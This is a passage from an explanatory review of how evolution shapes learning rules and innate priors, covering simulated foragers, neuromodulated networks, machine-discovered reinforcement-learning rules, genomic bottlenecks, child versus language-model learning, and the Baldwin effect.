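The figure of ten tasks applies to these small networks and this formula, and there is no reason to expect the same number in animals. Chalmers's genomes also didn't control the networks' starting weights, which were random. An animal's genome does influence its starting connection strengths, so when a task stays constant, selection could produce an inherited preference instead of fitting the learning rule to the task.

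### Simulated bees that learn from nectar alone

Chalmers's networks received the correct answer after every attempt, whereas a foraging animal finds out only how good its choice was. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved learning rules under this harder condition, in simulated bees that flew over a field of blue and yellow flowers. Each bee made 100 flights in its life, and its fitness was the average amount of nectar it collected per flight.

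Each bee had a small network that took in the colours in view, the changes in those colours and the nectar received. Its output determined whether the bee kept its heading or turned at random. Weights could change according to a formula with four coefficients:

Δ*w* = *η* × (*A* × input × output + *B* × input + *C* × output + *D*)

Here *η* is the learning rate. Of the bee's 28 genes, 15 described its network at birth, including which of seven possible connections existed. The other 13 controlled learning by setting the coefficients for two groups of connections, the learning rate, and four switches that could limit learning in one part of the network to times when another part was active.

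In each generation, every flower of one randomly chosen colour held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. One in five flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre, and the rest were empty. The two colours swapped nectar patterns once during each bee's life, at an unpredictable time, so no inherited colour preference could work for the bee's whole life.

Learning evolved in five of ten runs. In every run the bees first evolved to avoid landing on bare ground. In the successful runs, fitness rose a second time when eight genes that learning required came together almost simultaneously. Bees that lacked only one or two of the eight still did badly, so selection did little to build up the set gene by gene. This resembles the start-up problem in Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, and it may be why half the runs failed.

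The rule that evolved turns out to be a familiar one. In the successful bees, the weights for blue and yellow changed only on landing. At that moment the flower's colour drops out of view, which makes the input −1, and the output is the nectar received (*R*) minus the weight for that colour (*w*). Putting these values into the formula gives

Δ*w* = *η* × ((*C* − *A*) × (*R* − *w*) + *D* − *B*)

*C* − *A* averaged about 1.4 in the successful runs, so the main term is the prediction error multiplied by a positive number, as in the forager's rule. The remaining coefficients affected how much the bees explored. A positive *D*, for example, raised the weight of the colour the bee had not visited, so the bee eventually went back to check it.

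### Risk aversion as a by-product

Live bumblebees avoid flowers whose nectar supply varies. In an experiment by the ecologist Leslie Real, blue flowers always held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 and the rest held none. Both colours held the same amount on average, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers. The usual explanation is that each extra drop of nectar is worth less to a bee than the one before, so 6 microlitres are worth less than three times as much as 2.

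The simulated bees had no such diminishing returns, yet they also preferred the constant flower when both colours gave the same average. This might have been because the constant flower was the better one in their original world. Niv and colleagues therefore evolved new bees in a world where both colours gave constant amounts, 0.8 and 0.3 microlitres. These bees also avoided the variable flower, although they had never encountered one before.

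The cause was their high learning rate, about 0.8. Suppose a bee expects 0.5 from both colours and then lands on an empty flower of the variable colour. Its expectation for that colour drops to 0.1, so it switches to the constant colour. While it stays there, it learns nothing new about the variable colour, so its low expectation persists. If the flower had held nectar, the bee's expectation would have risen, but it would have kept visiting that colour and soon found an empty flower. Niv and colleagues proved that, when choosing between a variable flower and a constant one, a learner of this type visits the variable flower less than half the time at any learning rate above zero, and that it does so less often as the rate rises. The proof also yields a testable prediction that, among real bees, fast learners should avoid risk more than slow learners.

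In the simulation, selecting bees for learning also made them avoid risk, even though selection never favoured risk avoidance directly. Real bees may avoid risk for a different reason, since diminishing returns would lead to the same choices.

Niv and colleagues also tried a world in which both colours gave nectar only some of the time, which is probably closer to a real meadow. No learning evolved after thousands of generations. They think the rewards were too erratic for selection to act on the underlying pattern, although a bee with a lower learning rate could in principle have averaged them out.

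### Neurons that control when learning happens

The experimenters had provided the genetic switches that confined the bees' learning to the moment of landing. Nervous systems control learning in a similar way through neuromodulation, in which one neuron releases a chemical that alters how readily the connections onto another neuron change. In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008) tested whether this kind of control would evolve if mutations merely made it possible.

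Their simulated animal ran through a T-shaped maze with a large reward in one arm and a small one in the other, and then had to return home. The large reward moved after about 50 trips. A harder version of the maze had two turns and four ends. Mutations could add, duplicate or delete neurons, and a new neuron was equally likely to be ordinary or modulatory. The weight change had the same four-coefficient form as in the bees, multiplied by a new factor:

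Δ*w* = tanh(*m* / 2) × *η* × (*A* × input × output + *B* × input + *C* × output + *D*)

Here *m* is the total modulatory signal that reaches the neuron, and tanh converts it to a number between −1 and 1. Without a signal, the weights don't change, so a modulatory neuron can turn learning on and off in one part of the network.

Soltoggio and colleagues compared three kinds of network, with 50 evolutionary runs for each: networks whose weights never changed, networks whose weights changed at every step, and networks that could evolve modulatory neurons. In the simple maze, both kinds of learning network did far better than the fixed networks, and modulation added only a little. In the double maze, modulation helped considerably, and the modulated networks came close to the highest possible score. A likely reason is that the double maze requires the animal to remember a sequence of turns, and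 a network that never stops learning may overwrite what it has stored.

The same group had already tried modulatory neurons on Niv's foraging problem. In *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems* (2007), Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues let the network's layout evolve freely, and the resulting bees did better than Niv's. The limited set of connections in Niv's model therefore seems to have both helped and hindered selection.

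### When the rule is not enough by itself

Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, kept the learning rule fixed and evolved the network that used it. The rule occasionally disturbs neurons at random, then changes each connection in proportion to the disturbance, the input at that moment and the reward that follows. For each connection among 70 neurons, the genome set an innate weight and a plasticity value, about 9,800 numbers in all. The plasticity value determined how much learned changes to that connection counted.

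In each trial, a network received two signals in succession, each either 0 or 1, and had to answer 0 or 1. Sixteen tasks of this form are possible. Miconi used 14 of them for evolution and withheld the hardest, in which the network must indicate whether the two signals match, and its opposite. Each network's lifetime consisted of 400 trials of one task, and only its errors in the last 100 counted.

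Random networks with this rule learned very little. After 1,000 generations, networks with the same rule could learn the withheld task, which none of their ancestors had encountered. When Miconi switched off weight changes and repeated the experiment with an easier withheld task, the networks failed on that task and the training tasks. Success therefore depended on both the rule and the evolved network. Miconi found no obvious pattern in the evolved values, so whatever made the rule effective was spread across thousands of connections.

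This makes *L* harder to separate from *w*₀ than it looks in the notation. The same formula for updating weights can be nearly useless in one network and effective in another, and selection can improve learning without changing the formula. However, the tasks were very simple, and Miconi describes them as closer to learning to memorise than to learning to learn.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

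*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, describes a much larger search, in which a neural network replaced the formula as the learning rule. Many artificial agents learned with this one rule, each in its own environment. The rule network began with random values, so the agents' updates were random at first. The program repeatedly estimated how well the agents were doing and adjusted the rule network to make them do better.

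The researchers also had each agent make predictions with no assigned meaning, and the search determined how they were used. Some of these predictions came to anticipate large rewards. The first version of the rule, discovered on 57 Atari video games, also worked on two collections of games that weren't used in its discovery. Adding those collections to the search produced a second version, and the researchers tested both versions on three further games. The discovered rules matched or outperformed the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks. As in Chalmers's experiment, more variety helped, and the rule improved as the environments became more numerous, diverse and complex.

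The search did not work like natural selection, though. If *φ* stands for all the values in the rule network and *J* for the agents' performance, each step of the search is

*φ* ← *φ* + *ε* × ∂*J*/∂*φ*

where *ε* is a small step size. The derivative ∂*J*/∂*φ* gives, for every value in the rule, the amount by which performance would change if that value increased slightly. To calculate it, the program traces how each value affected the changes in an agent's weights, and how those changes affected its rewards. It then adjusts all the values at once, each in the direction that should help.

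Natural selection has no access to such derivatives. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which of its genes helped and which did harm. A population can still become fitter, but only by producing many variants, most of which die out. One advantage of selection is that it can act on all-or-nothing traits, such as whether a connection exists, which have no derivative.

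Miconi's method falls between the two. It made 500 mutated copies of a single genome, scored each one over a lifetime, and combined the mutations, weighted by their scores, into an estimate of the derivative. Like selection, it used only one score per individual. But it moved the parent genome in the estimated direction, whereas in nature each survivor passes on its own genes. Miconi chose this method because a lifetime lasted 20,000 time steps, which seemed too long to trace effects backwards.

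Oh and colleagues therefore showed that a search with derivatives can start from a random rule and reach an effective general learning rule that no person designed. They did not show whether selection could reach such a rule from counts of offspring, or how many generations that would take. Chalmers, Niv and Soltoggio provide better evidence on selection because their methods relied on mutation and differential reproduction, though their rules were far simpler.

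Some newer machine learning research again uses populations of competing rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which each candidate is a complete program for updating an agent, and a language model writes the mutations and combines parent programs. The resulting rules were competitive on several standard tests after the researchers tuned the rules' learning parameters. The researchers excluded standard reinforcement-learning mechanisms to force the search to find something new. But the language model was trained on human writing about algorithms, so its mutations are much better informed than random ones.

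### What the experimenters supplied

One objection to all these studies is that the experimenters supplied the building blocks and the tasks, so the search only had to combine the blocks. This objection applies more strongly to some studies than to others.

| Study | What the experimenters fixed | What the search could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Ten-term formula, network layout, correct answers | Size and sign of each term |
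| Niv and colleagues | Four-term formula, seven possible connections, nectar signal | Coefficients, starting weights, which connections exist, when learning occurs |
| Soltoggio and colleagues | Four-term formula, two types of neuron, reward signal | Coefficients, starting weights, number and type of neurons, their connections |
| Miconi | Complete learning rule, 70 neurons, reward signal | Innate weight and plasticity of each connection |
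| Oh and colleagues | Information available to the rule, environments, rewards | Every value in the rule network |

The objection applies most strongly to Chalmers, who knew in advance that the formula could express the delta rule and acknowledged that this might look like rigging the search. A more complicated rule would need either a much longer genome or a code designed with that rule in mind. The restriction also matters for explaining how animals learn. Trimmer, McNamara and colleagues point out in *Does natural selection favour the Rescorla-Wagner rule?* that the Rescorla-Wagner rule fits much of animal learning but is often not optimal. A search confined to short formulas of this kind can't show that selection would favour it over a better rule.

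Chalmers suggested encoding rules as branching structures that could grow as they evolved. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports a similar search, which mutated and selected graphs of mathematical operations. It found new rules that people could read and that worked on other tasks. Structures that can grow let the search build longer formulas, but as *RLDISCOVER* (2026) notes, the operations still come from a library that the researchers define.

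Still, the building blocks were not enough to produce learning on their own. Chalmers's first rules performed at chance, half of Niv's runs never produced learning, and Miconi's complete rule achieved little in a random network. Some of the building blocks are also biologically realistic. Niv and colleagues cite experiments on sea slugs and mammalian brain tissue in which activity at one connection altered others nearby and chemical signals controlled when connections changed. An animal with such a nervous system already has roughly the building blocks that the simulations started with. The simulations show how selection could turn these into a useful rule, but not how the building blocks themselves arose.

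Nature also supplies the tasks, so it is reasonable for an experimenter to do the same. But the way simulated animals encounter them could be unrealistic. Chalmers scored every rule on all its tasks in every generation, as if each animal lived 20 separate lives. Miconi gave each network a single task, chosen at random, and Niv gave each bee one life in one flower field. Useful rules evolved in Miconi's and Niv's experiments too, so the variety can be spread across a population or across generations, without any individual having to experience all of it.

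The experimenters may also have designed tasks that happen to suit learning. To address this, Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, applied the method of Oh and colleagues to sixteen environments made from neural networks with random values, rather than to games that people had designed. The budget allowed only one run, which showed that a rule can be discovered this way, but not how reliably. Gaspard also screened the random environments, so the set of tasks was not entirely random.

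## Why a learner needs prior assumptions, and how many a genome can carry

Miconi's networks needed suitable inherited weights as well as a good learning rule. Every learner needs something of this kind, because several rules always fit the same observations. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, but the formula

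*f*(*n*) = 2*n* + (4/3) × (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, because one of the brackets is zero each time, and its fifth value is 42. With another number in place of 4/3, the fifth value can be anything. People choose 10 because they prefer simple formulas, and the four numbers do nothing to justify that preference.

The forager can face the same problem. Suppose every fruit it has eaten was either red, soft and sweet or green, hard and sour. "Red fruit is sweet" and "soft fruit is sweet" both fit all its meals, and their predictions differ only for hard red fruit and soft green fruit. The error-correcting rule raises both weights equally until they add up to 1. A forager born with 0.2 on redness and 0 on softness ends with 0.6 and 0.4, so it prefers a hard red fruit to a soft green one. A forager born with 0 on redness and 0.2 on softness ends with the opposite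 preference after the same meals. More meals of this kind would not change either preference, because the prediction error is already zero.

The starting weights act as an innate prior, or inherited bias. Even the forager that starts with both weights at zero has a bias. It ends with 0.5 on each, which amounts to assuming that cues that occur together deserve equal credit.

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this point. Suppose fruits differ in three yes-or-no cues, which makes eight kinds. After a forager has tasted six, the other two could both be sweet, both be sour, or be one of each, with either one the sweet one. If these four possibilities are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time on average. Zador concludes that any learner must restrict what it can learn.

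In the real world, though, the four possibilities are not equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that a general preference for simple answers, those a short computer program could produce, may be enough to learn them. A learner therefore needs some bias, but it may not need many specific ones.

### Zador's argument from early ability

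Zador argues that animals need specific prior assumptions, because they become competent too early for learning to explain their abilities. Spiders hunt from birth, colts walk within hours, and squirrels jump from tree to tree within months.

Learning from labelled examples is too slow to produce such abilities. One network that answered questions about images needed more than 10 million question-and-answer pairs. A child who asked a question every three seconds, day and night, would take about a year to collect that many.

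An animal also receives a huge amount of unlabelled sensory input, and Zador concedes that no known principle rules out an algorithm that could learn from it very efficiently. But a colt has only a few hours of input before it walks. The weakest step in the argument is inferring the limits of all algorithms from the limits of known ones.

Zador also argues that a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth should outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up, unless learning leads to a higher adult level.

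Experiments that remove the opportunity to learn support the conclusion more directly. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites two. In one, oldfield mice, which dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, still dug them when raised by foster parents of a related species that digs simpler burrows. In the other, researchers blocked all neural activity in developing fish. As soon as activity returned, the fish swam and responded appropriately to what they saw. These results show that some complex behaviour needs no learning. Zador's claim that most animal behaviour is innate is harder to test, and he treats humans as an outlier because they spend so long learning.

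### How much wiring a genome can specify

Innate behaviour has to pass through the genome. Each of the four DNA bases carries 2 bits of information, so Zador's figures give an upper limit on what the human genome can hold:

3 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To list them, a genome would have to record which neuron each connection leads to. Numbering 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is the first power of 2 above 10¹¹. The complete list would need

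10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a little less than Zador's factor of a million. Other assumptions change the figure but leave a large gap. Alexei Koulakov, Zador's colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, estimates a ratio of 400,000 for the cortex. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per connection, which it treats as implausibly low, and the brain still needs about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. All these calculations overstate how much the genome can store about the brain, because they assume that every base describes it.

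The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 91,000 needed for a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which. The human genome is only about 30 times larger, but the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons.

The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. Short rules can build large structures. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Experience need not set every connection that the genome doesn't list. Some may repeat a pattern, some may form at random and some may depend on learning, and the calculation doesn't show how many are of each kind. But it does imply that innate priors must be ones that compact rules can build.

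Zador suggests that this limit may be useful, because a small genome favours general wiring rules over details that suit only one situation. In support, Zador argues that the human genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. That comparison is weak because much of the DNA in very large genomes is repeated sequence, which adds little information.

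### A small network that generates a large one

Whether compact rules can produce useful behaviour is a question that simulations can address. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Their procedure for recognising handwritten digits had five steps:

1. Give each neuron in the large network a label of ten binary digits.
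2. Train the large network briefly on the task, starting from random weights in the first round.
3. Train the small network to predict the weight of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins.
4. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's predictions.
5. Return to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

The small network plays the part of the genome, and the large one grows from it. The aim is to minimise

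*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γ* × *H*(*G*)

where *E*₀(*G*) is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H*(*G*) is the size of the genome *G*, and *γ* sets how much size matters. In practice, the researchers chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

| Task | Values in the large network | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of a fully trained network |
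|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500 times | Close to trained level | Trained level |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | 4.9 times | Close to trained level | Trained level |

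When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, performance fell to 10%, the score expected from guessing on either image task. The genomic network had therefore captured a pattern of connections, not just a suitable range of weights. The compression is still far short of the brain's, but larger networks could be compressed further because the minimum size of the genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

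On the photographs, the networks given a good start began at a higher level than networks with random starting weights, but they then improved along the same curve, so they did not learn faster. An innate prior can thus let an animal skip the early part of learning without making it a better learner.

Transfer to new tasks depended on what the tasks had in common. Weights compressed for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothing. Weights compressed for the photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the uncompressed weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers. With only the first layer transferred, which responds to simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. The last two layers were specific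 to the old categories, and transferring them made learning slower than starting from random weights.

Compression also discouraged odd solutions. Without it, the simulated cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, networks with compressed weights adapted faster because they didn't have to unlearn these movements. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome can favour general solutions, though the digit experiment shows that compression doesn't guarantee them.

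The procedure follows derivatives, like the search by Oh and colleagues, and feeds what the large network learns back into the genome, so it is not a model of natural selection. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Their results show that compact descriptions of useful networks exist, but not that mutation and selection could find them.

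Later versions changed what the genome describes. In the model by Lachi and colleagues, it stores an average weight and a spread for each pair of cell types, and each individual draws its weights at random from these distributions. This worked better than the fixed version at high compression and worse at low compression. A hundred networks from a single genome differed widely in how well they controlled a four-legged body with normal or longer legs. Random wiring could help a lineage survive a sudden change, since some individuals may happen to suit the new conditions.

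In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a large network from copies of one module and used a small network to generate only the links between them. As the memory tasks grew harder and the large network gained modules, the number of values to train stayed almost constant. With direct training, that number rose in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of their size. Networks with small modules also withstood random disturbances to their links better when the links were generated than when they were trained directly.

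### How far plentiful data can replace a prior

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue for weak priors in *Direct-fit to nature*. They say that a brain with trillions of adjustable connections can fit the world directly if it receives enough varied data, without inheriting or discovering the underlying rules. Such a learner interpolates, handling a new case by its similarity to cases it has met.

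They illustrate this with a network of about 180,000 adjustable weights, trained on 10,000 points from a regular wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range as well as the true formula did, but failed outside it. They then trained it on an irregular curve from −15 to 15 that no simple formula describes, and it predicted new points across the whole range, so the wider data made up for its inability to extrapolate.

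A few hard red fruits would show the forager whether redness or softness matters, but a thousand more soft red ones would not. Hasson and colleagues therefore require data that are broad as well as dense. They also require a structured world, many adjustable values, a suitable goal for learning, and some restraint on the fitting so that the learner doesn't memorise noise. The last two are themselves prior assumptions, which an animal must get from somewhere.

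Hasson and colleagues therefore disagree with Zador less than it first appears. They agree that no brain is a blank slate, and they cite Zador for the possibility that the genome imposes very strong priors. They reject the need for innate knowledge of particular subjects, such as grammar or object permanence, when experience can supply it. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports simulations that support this view for vision, and proposes that newborns learn to see with a generic system that tracks how one view changes into the next. But direct fitting needs dense experience, so it can't explain the colt that walks within hours of birth or the fish that swam without earlier neural activity.

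### Children and language models

Language is a harder case, because children learn it over years. Hasson and colleagues consider a child's input of several million words a year to be rich. Language models, which learn to predict text, usually need far more. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that children receive 10 million to 100 million words in early childhood, while many current large models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion.

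Linguists have long argued that a child's input is too ambiguous to learn from without innate grammatical knowledge. For example, a child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "The dog that is barking has eaten", where the correct question begins with "has". Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, put the share of such evidence at 0.22%, and an earlier estimate was below 0.1%. Yet children consistently apply the main-clause rule from about age four and a half.

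Yang and colleagues trained networks without built-in grammar on 10 million to 100 million words. The smaller sets were mostly transcribed speech. Even with only 10 million words, the networks did better than chance on tests of four such problems, which counts against the claim that these rules can be learned only with innate grammar. But the networks used additional input less efficiently than children seem to, although the tests differed too much for an exact comparison. Three added biases, two linguistic and one general, improved the networks' grammar overall but did not consistently help on the four problems. Human efficiency may depend on a different kind of bias, or on more than bias.

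*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn more words from each additional unit of experience than from the one before, while language models do not, even when they train on speech addressed to children. A head start like the one in Shuvaev and colleagues' image experiments would not produce this pattern, because it put networks further along the learning curve without changing the curve's shape. Children seem to get better at learning, perhaps because their brains mature on an inherited schedule, or because the words they know help them learn others. Children also see, act and talk with people, whereas these models receive only text, so the difference in data doesn't measure how much children inherit.

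## How the ability to learn changes what becomes innate

Shuvaev and colleagues' procedure wrote what its networks learned into their genes. Animals can't do this, but their learning can still influence which innate priors evolve. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin explained how in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896). Radick's *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* reports that Henry Fairfield Osborn and Conwy Lloyd Morgan independently proposed the same idea that year. Biologists were then divided over Weismann's barrier, because some instincts looked like habits that earlier generations had learned.

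### Baldwin's two steps

Baldwin imagined animals that held objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Some discovered how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, and the young that failed to do so died. The survivors had inherited hands and brains that let them learn the grip. Each new generation had to learn it again, and doing so kept the lineage alive until variations arose that made the grip instinctive.

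The argument has two steps. First, animals that inherit only part of an ability survive because they can learn the rest. Then, among animals that can all acquire the behaviour, selection favours those that need to learn less. At both steps, new inherited variations arise by chance, and learning affects only which of them last. Morgan called learned adjustments the "foster-parents or nurses" of inherited variations, rather than their parents.

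The second step needs a reason. If every young animal can learn the grip, being born with it seems to bring no advantage, and Baldwin himself wrote that the species might wait indefinitely for the instinct. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, finds the reason in the cost of learning. Suppose an animal is born with behaviour *I* and learns the better behaviour *J*. Its fitness is then

fitness = *f*(*J*) − *C*(*I*, *J*)

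where *f*(*J*) is the fitness of an animal born with *J*, and *C*(*I*, *J*) is the cost of getting from *I* to *J* by learning. If each lesson costs one meal, an animal that needs five lessons eats 15 more meals than an animal that needs 20. If lessons cost nothing, the two do equally well and selection cannot favour the innate version. A very high cost can also block the process, because selection may then remove learning before it has helped anyone.

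### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which provides no benefit unless all 20 are set correctly. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations works.

One gene controls each connection and can be right, wrong or learnable. In the first generation of 1,000 individuals, each gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being learnable. During its life, an individual gets up to 1,000 trials. In each trial it sets all its learnable connections at random, and if the network works, it keeps those settings and stops. This assumes that it can recognise success. Its fitness is

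fitness = 1 + 19 × *n* / 1,000

where *n* is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. An individual that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 genes right has a fitness of 20. Fitter individuals are more likely to become parents. Each child receives the first part of one parent's string of genes and the remainder of the other's, and learnable genes pass on as learnable, whatever the parent discovered. There is no mutation.

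An individual with even one wrong gene can't succeed. The probability of having none is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the first 1,000 individuals can learn the solution. They have an average of 13 learnable genes out of 20, and an individual with 13 has an 11% chance of success in 1,000 trials. Averaged over all possible numbers of learnable genes, the first generation contains 0.6 successful learners. If every gene were either right or wrong, with equal chances, it would contain an average of 0.001 successful individuals.

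The fitness formula also gives the average fitness of individuals that have no wrong genes:

| Learnable genes (the others are right) | Chance of success per trial | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
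| 5 | 1 in 32 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | Almost 100% | 19.9 |
| 0 | No trials needed | Born with it | 20 |

Without learning, the last column would be 1 in every row except the bottom one. The solution would be an isolated fitness peak, and selection would have nothing to act on until an individual was born with it. Learning creates a slope around the peak. An individual with 10 right genes and 10 learnable ones is fitter than one with 7 right and 13 learnable, so selection can accumulate right genes a few at a time.

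According to the summary of the simulation in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, leaving about 55% of genes right and 45% learnable. *How to Shift Bias* reports an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, which is what the formula gives for an individual with nine learnable genes.

### Why some genes stay learnable

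Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to replace the last few learnable genes, because a few trials are enough to set them. In the table, reducing the number of learnable genes from ten to eight nearly doubles fitness, but reducing it from two to none raises fitness by less than half a percent.

This doesn't fully explain why nine learnable genes remain, since an individual with eight would be about 30% fitter. Chance probably explains much of the rest. By the same calculation, the first successful learner typically has about 11 learnable genes, and these spread along with its right ones. If the right version of a gene dies out, it cannot return, because there is no mutation. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) describes a run in which every individual carried the learnable version of the same gene by generation 91, so no descendant could be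 born with the complete network.

Fontanari and Santos object that runs like this show only that selection favours the ability to learn, whereas the Baldwin effect requires the learned behaviour to become innate. They therefore repeated the simulation at least 100,000 times for each setting and followed the populations until the outcome was certain. The genotype with all 20 genes right took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated that without learning it would take over in about one run in 10 million.

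The right genotype was most likely to take over when individuals had roughly 250 learning trials instead of 1,000. With too few trials, hardly anyone succeeds, but with too many, an individual with several learnable genes does almost as well as one born with the solution.

### Whether the population needed learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They argued that even if an individual with all 20 right genes appeared, mating would break up the combination. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument is wrong. When such an individual mates with a random partner, the child has about a 1 in 19 chance of getting all 20 right genes. But the individual is 20 times as likely as others to be chosen as a parent, and 20 × 1/19 is slightly more than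 1, so the combination tends to spread once it appears.

In the simulations without learning, half the genes started out right and half wrong. The right genotype took over in 17.2% of populations of 1,000 individuals, after an average of 174 generations. It took over in almost all populations of about 10,000.

This is compatible with the estimate of one in 10 million because the two comparisons start from different populations. Fontanari and Santos started with only a quarter of the genes right, because a learnable gene is useless to an individual that cannot learn. Santos and colleagues replaced the learnable genes with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Learning therefore helps enormously when right genes are rare, but Fontanari and Santos found that it makes the innate solution less likely when right genes are common and learnable genes are scarce.

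How much this effect matters in nature depends on whether real abilities are useless in partial form. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the effect is of little interest if partial forms of an ability are already useful, because selection can then improve it step by step without learning. Fontanari and Santos think that abilities with no useful partial form are unlikely to exist. Cooperation can also make partial forms useful. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, so that a group of four succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes per individual rose quickly to 16 and then more slowly, since groups were already succeeding 97% of the time.

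The simulation also unrealistically gives every connection its own gene, which Zador's calculation rules out for a large brain. If genes encode wiring rules, an animal might learn a useful behaviour by changing a few connections, while no small genetic change could produce the same result. Mayley argues that behaviour can become innate only if similar behaviours tend to have similar genotypes. Nolfi and Floreano report that Mayley's later simulations supported this: more of what individuals learned became innate when similarity in behaviour matched similarity in genotype more closely, and when learning reduced fitness more.

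### When learning slows genetic change

Learning can also protect animals with poor innate behaviour from selection. Mayley later named this the hiding effect, because learning hides differences between genotypes. In a model of this effect by the biologist Daniel Papaj, insects must adapt to a new host plant. Each insect has an innate response *x* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and learning moves every insect's response towards 1 over 100 trials.

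Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, give the formulas, which make it possible to compare two insects:

| Innate response | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.982 | 2.7 times |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 1.2 times |

Without learning, the insect with the better innate response is more than twice as fit, but with learning it is only about 1% fitter, so learning makes selection for the better response much weaker.

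Paenke and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. They define a gain function,

*g*(*x*) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning

for an animal with innate value *x*. If *g* rises as *x* gets closer to the best value, animals that are already better gain proportionally more, and learning speeds up evolution. If *g* falls, learning slows it down. In Papaj's model *g* falls everywhere. In Hinton and Nowlan's, individuals with fewer learnable genes gain more from their trials, so learning speeds up evolution. The test applies only while a population is climbing a single slope, and it can't predict how long a population will take to cross a region of low fitness.

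Learning can both speed up and slow down the evolution of innate aptitude in the same system. *How learning can change the course of evolution* compares simulated agents that could not learn with two kinds that could. Agents that learned which actions to take evolved greater innate aptitude faster than the non-learners. Agents that could also improve their skill by learning evolved innate aptitude more slowly, presumably because practice made up for low aptitude.

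Mery and Kawecki tested this in living fruit flies. They measured how the innate preference changed over 23 generations in populations where the same fruit was always the right one. They also bred flies from eggs laid on that fruit without giving the flies any chance to learn that the other fruit was bitter.
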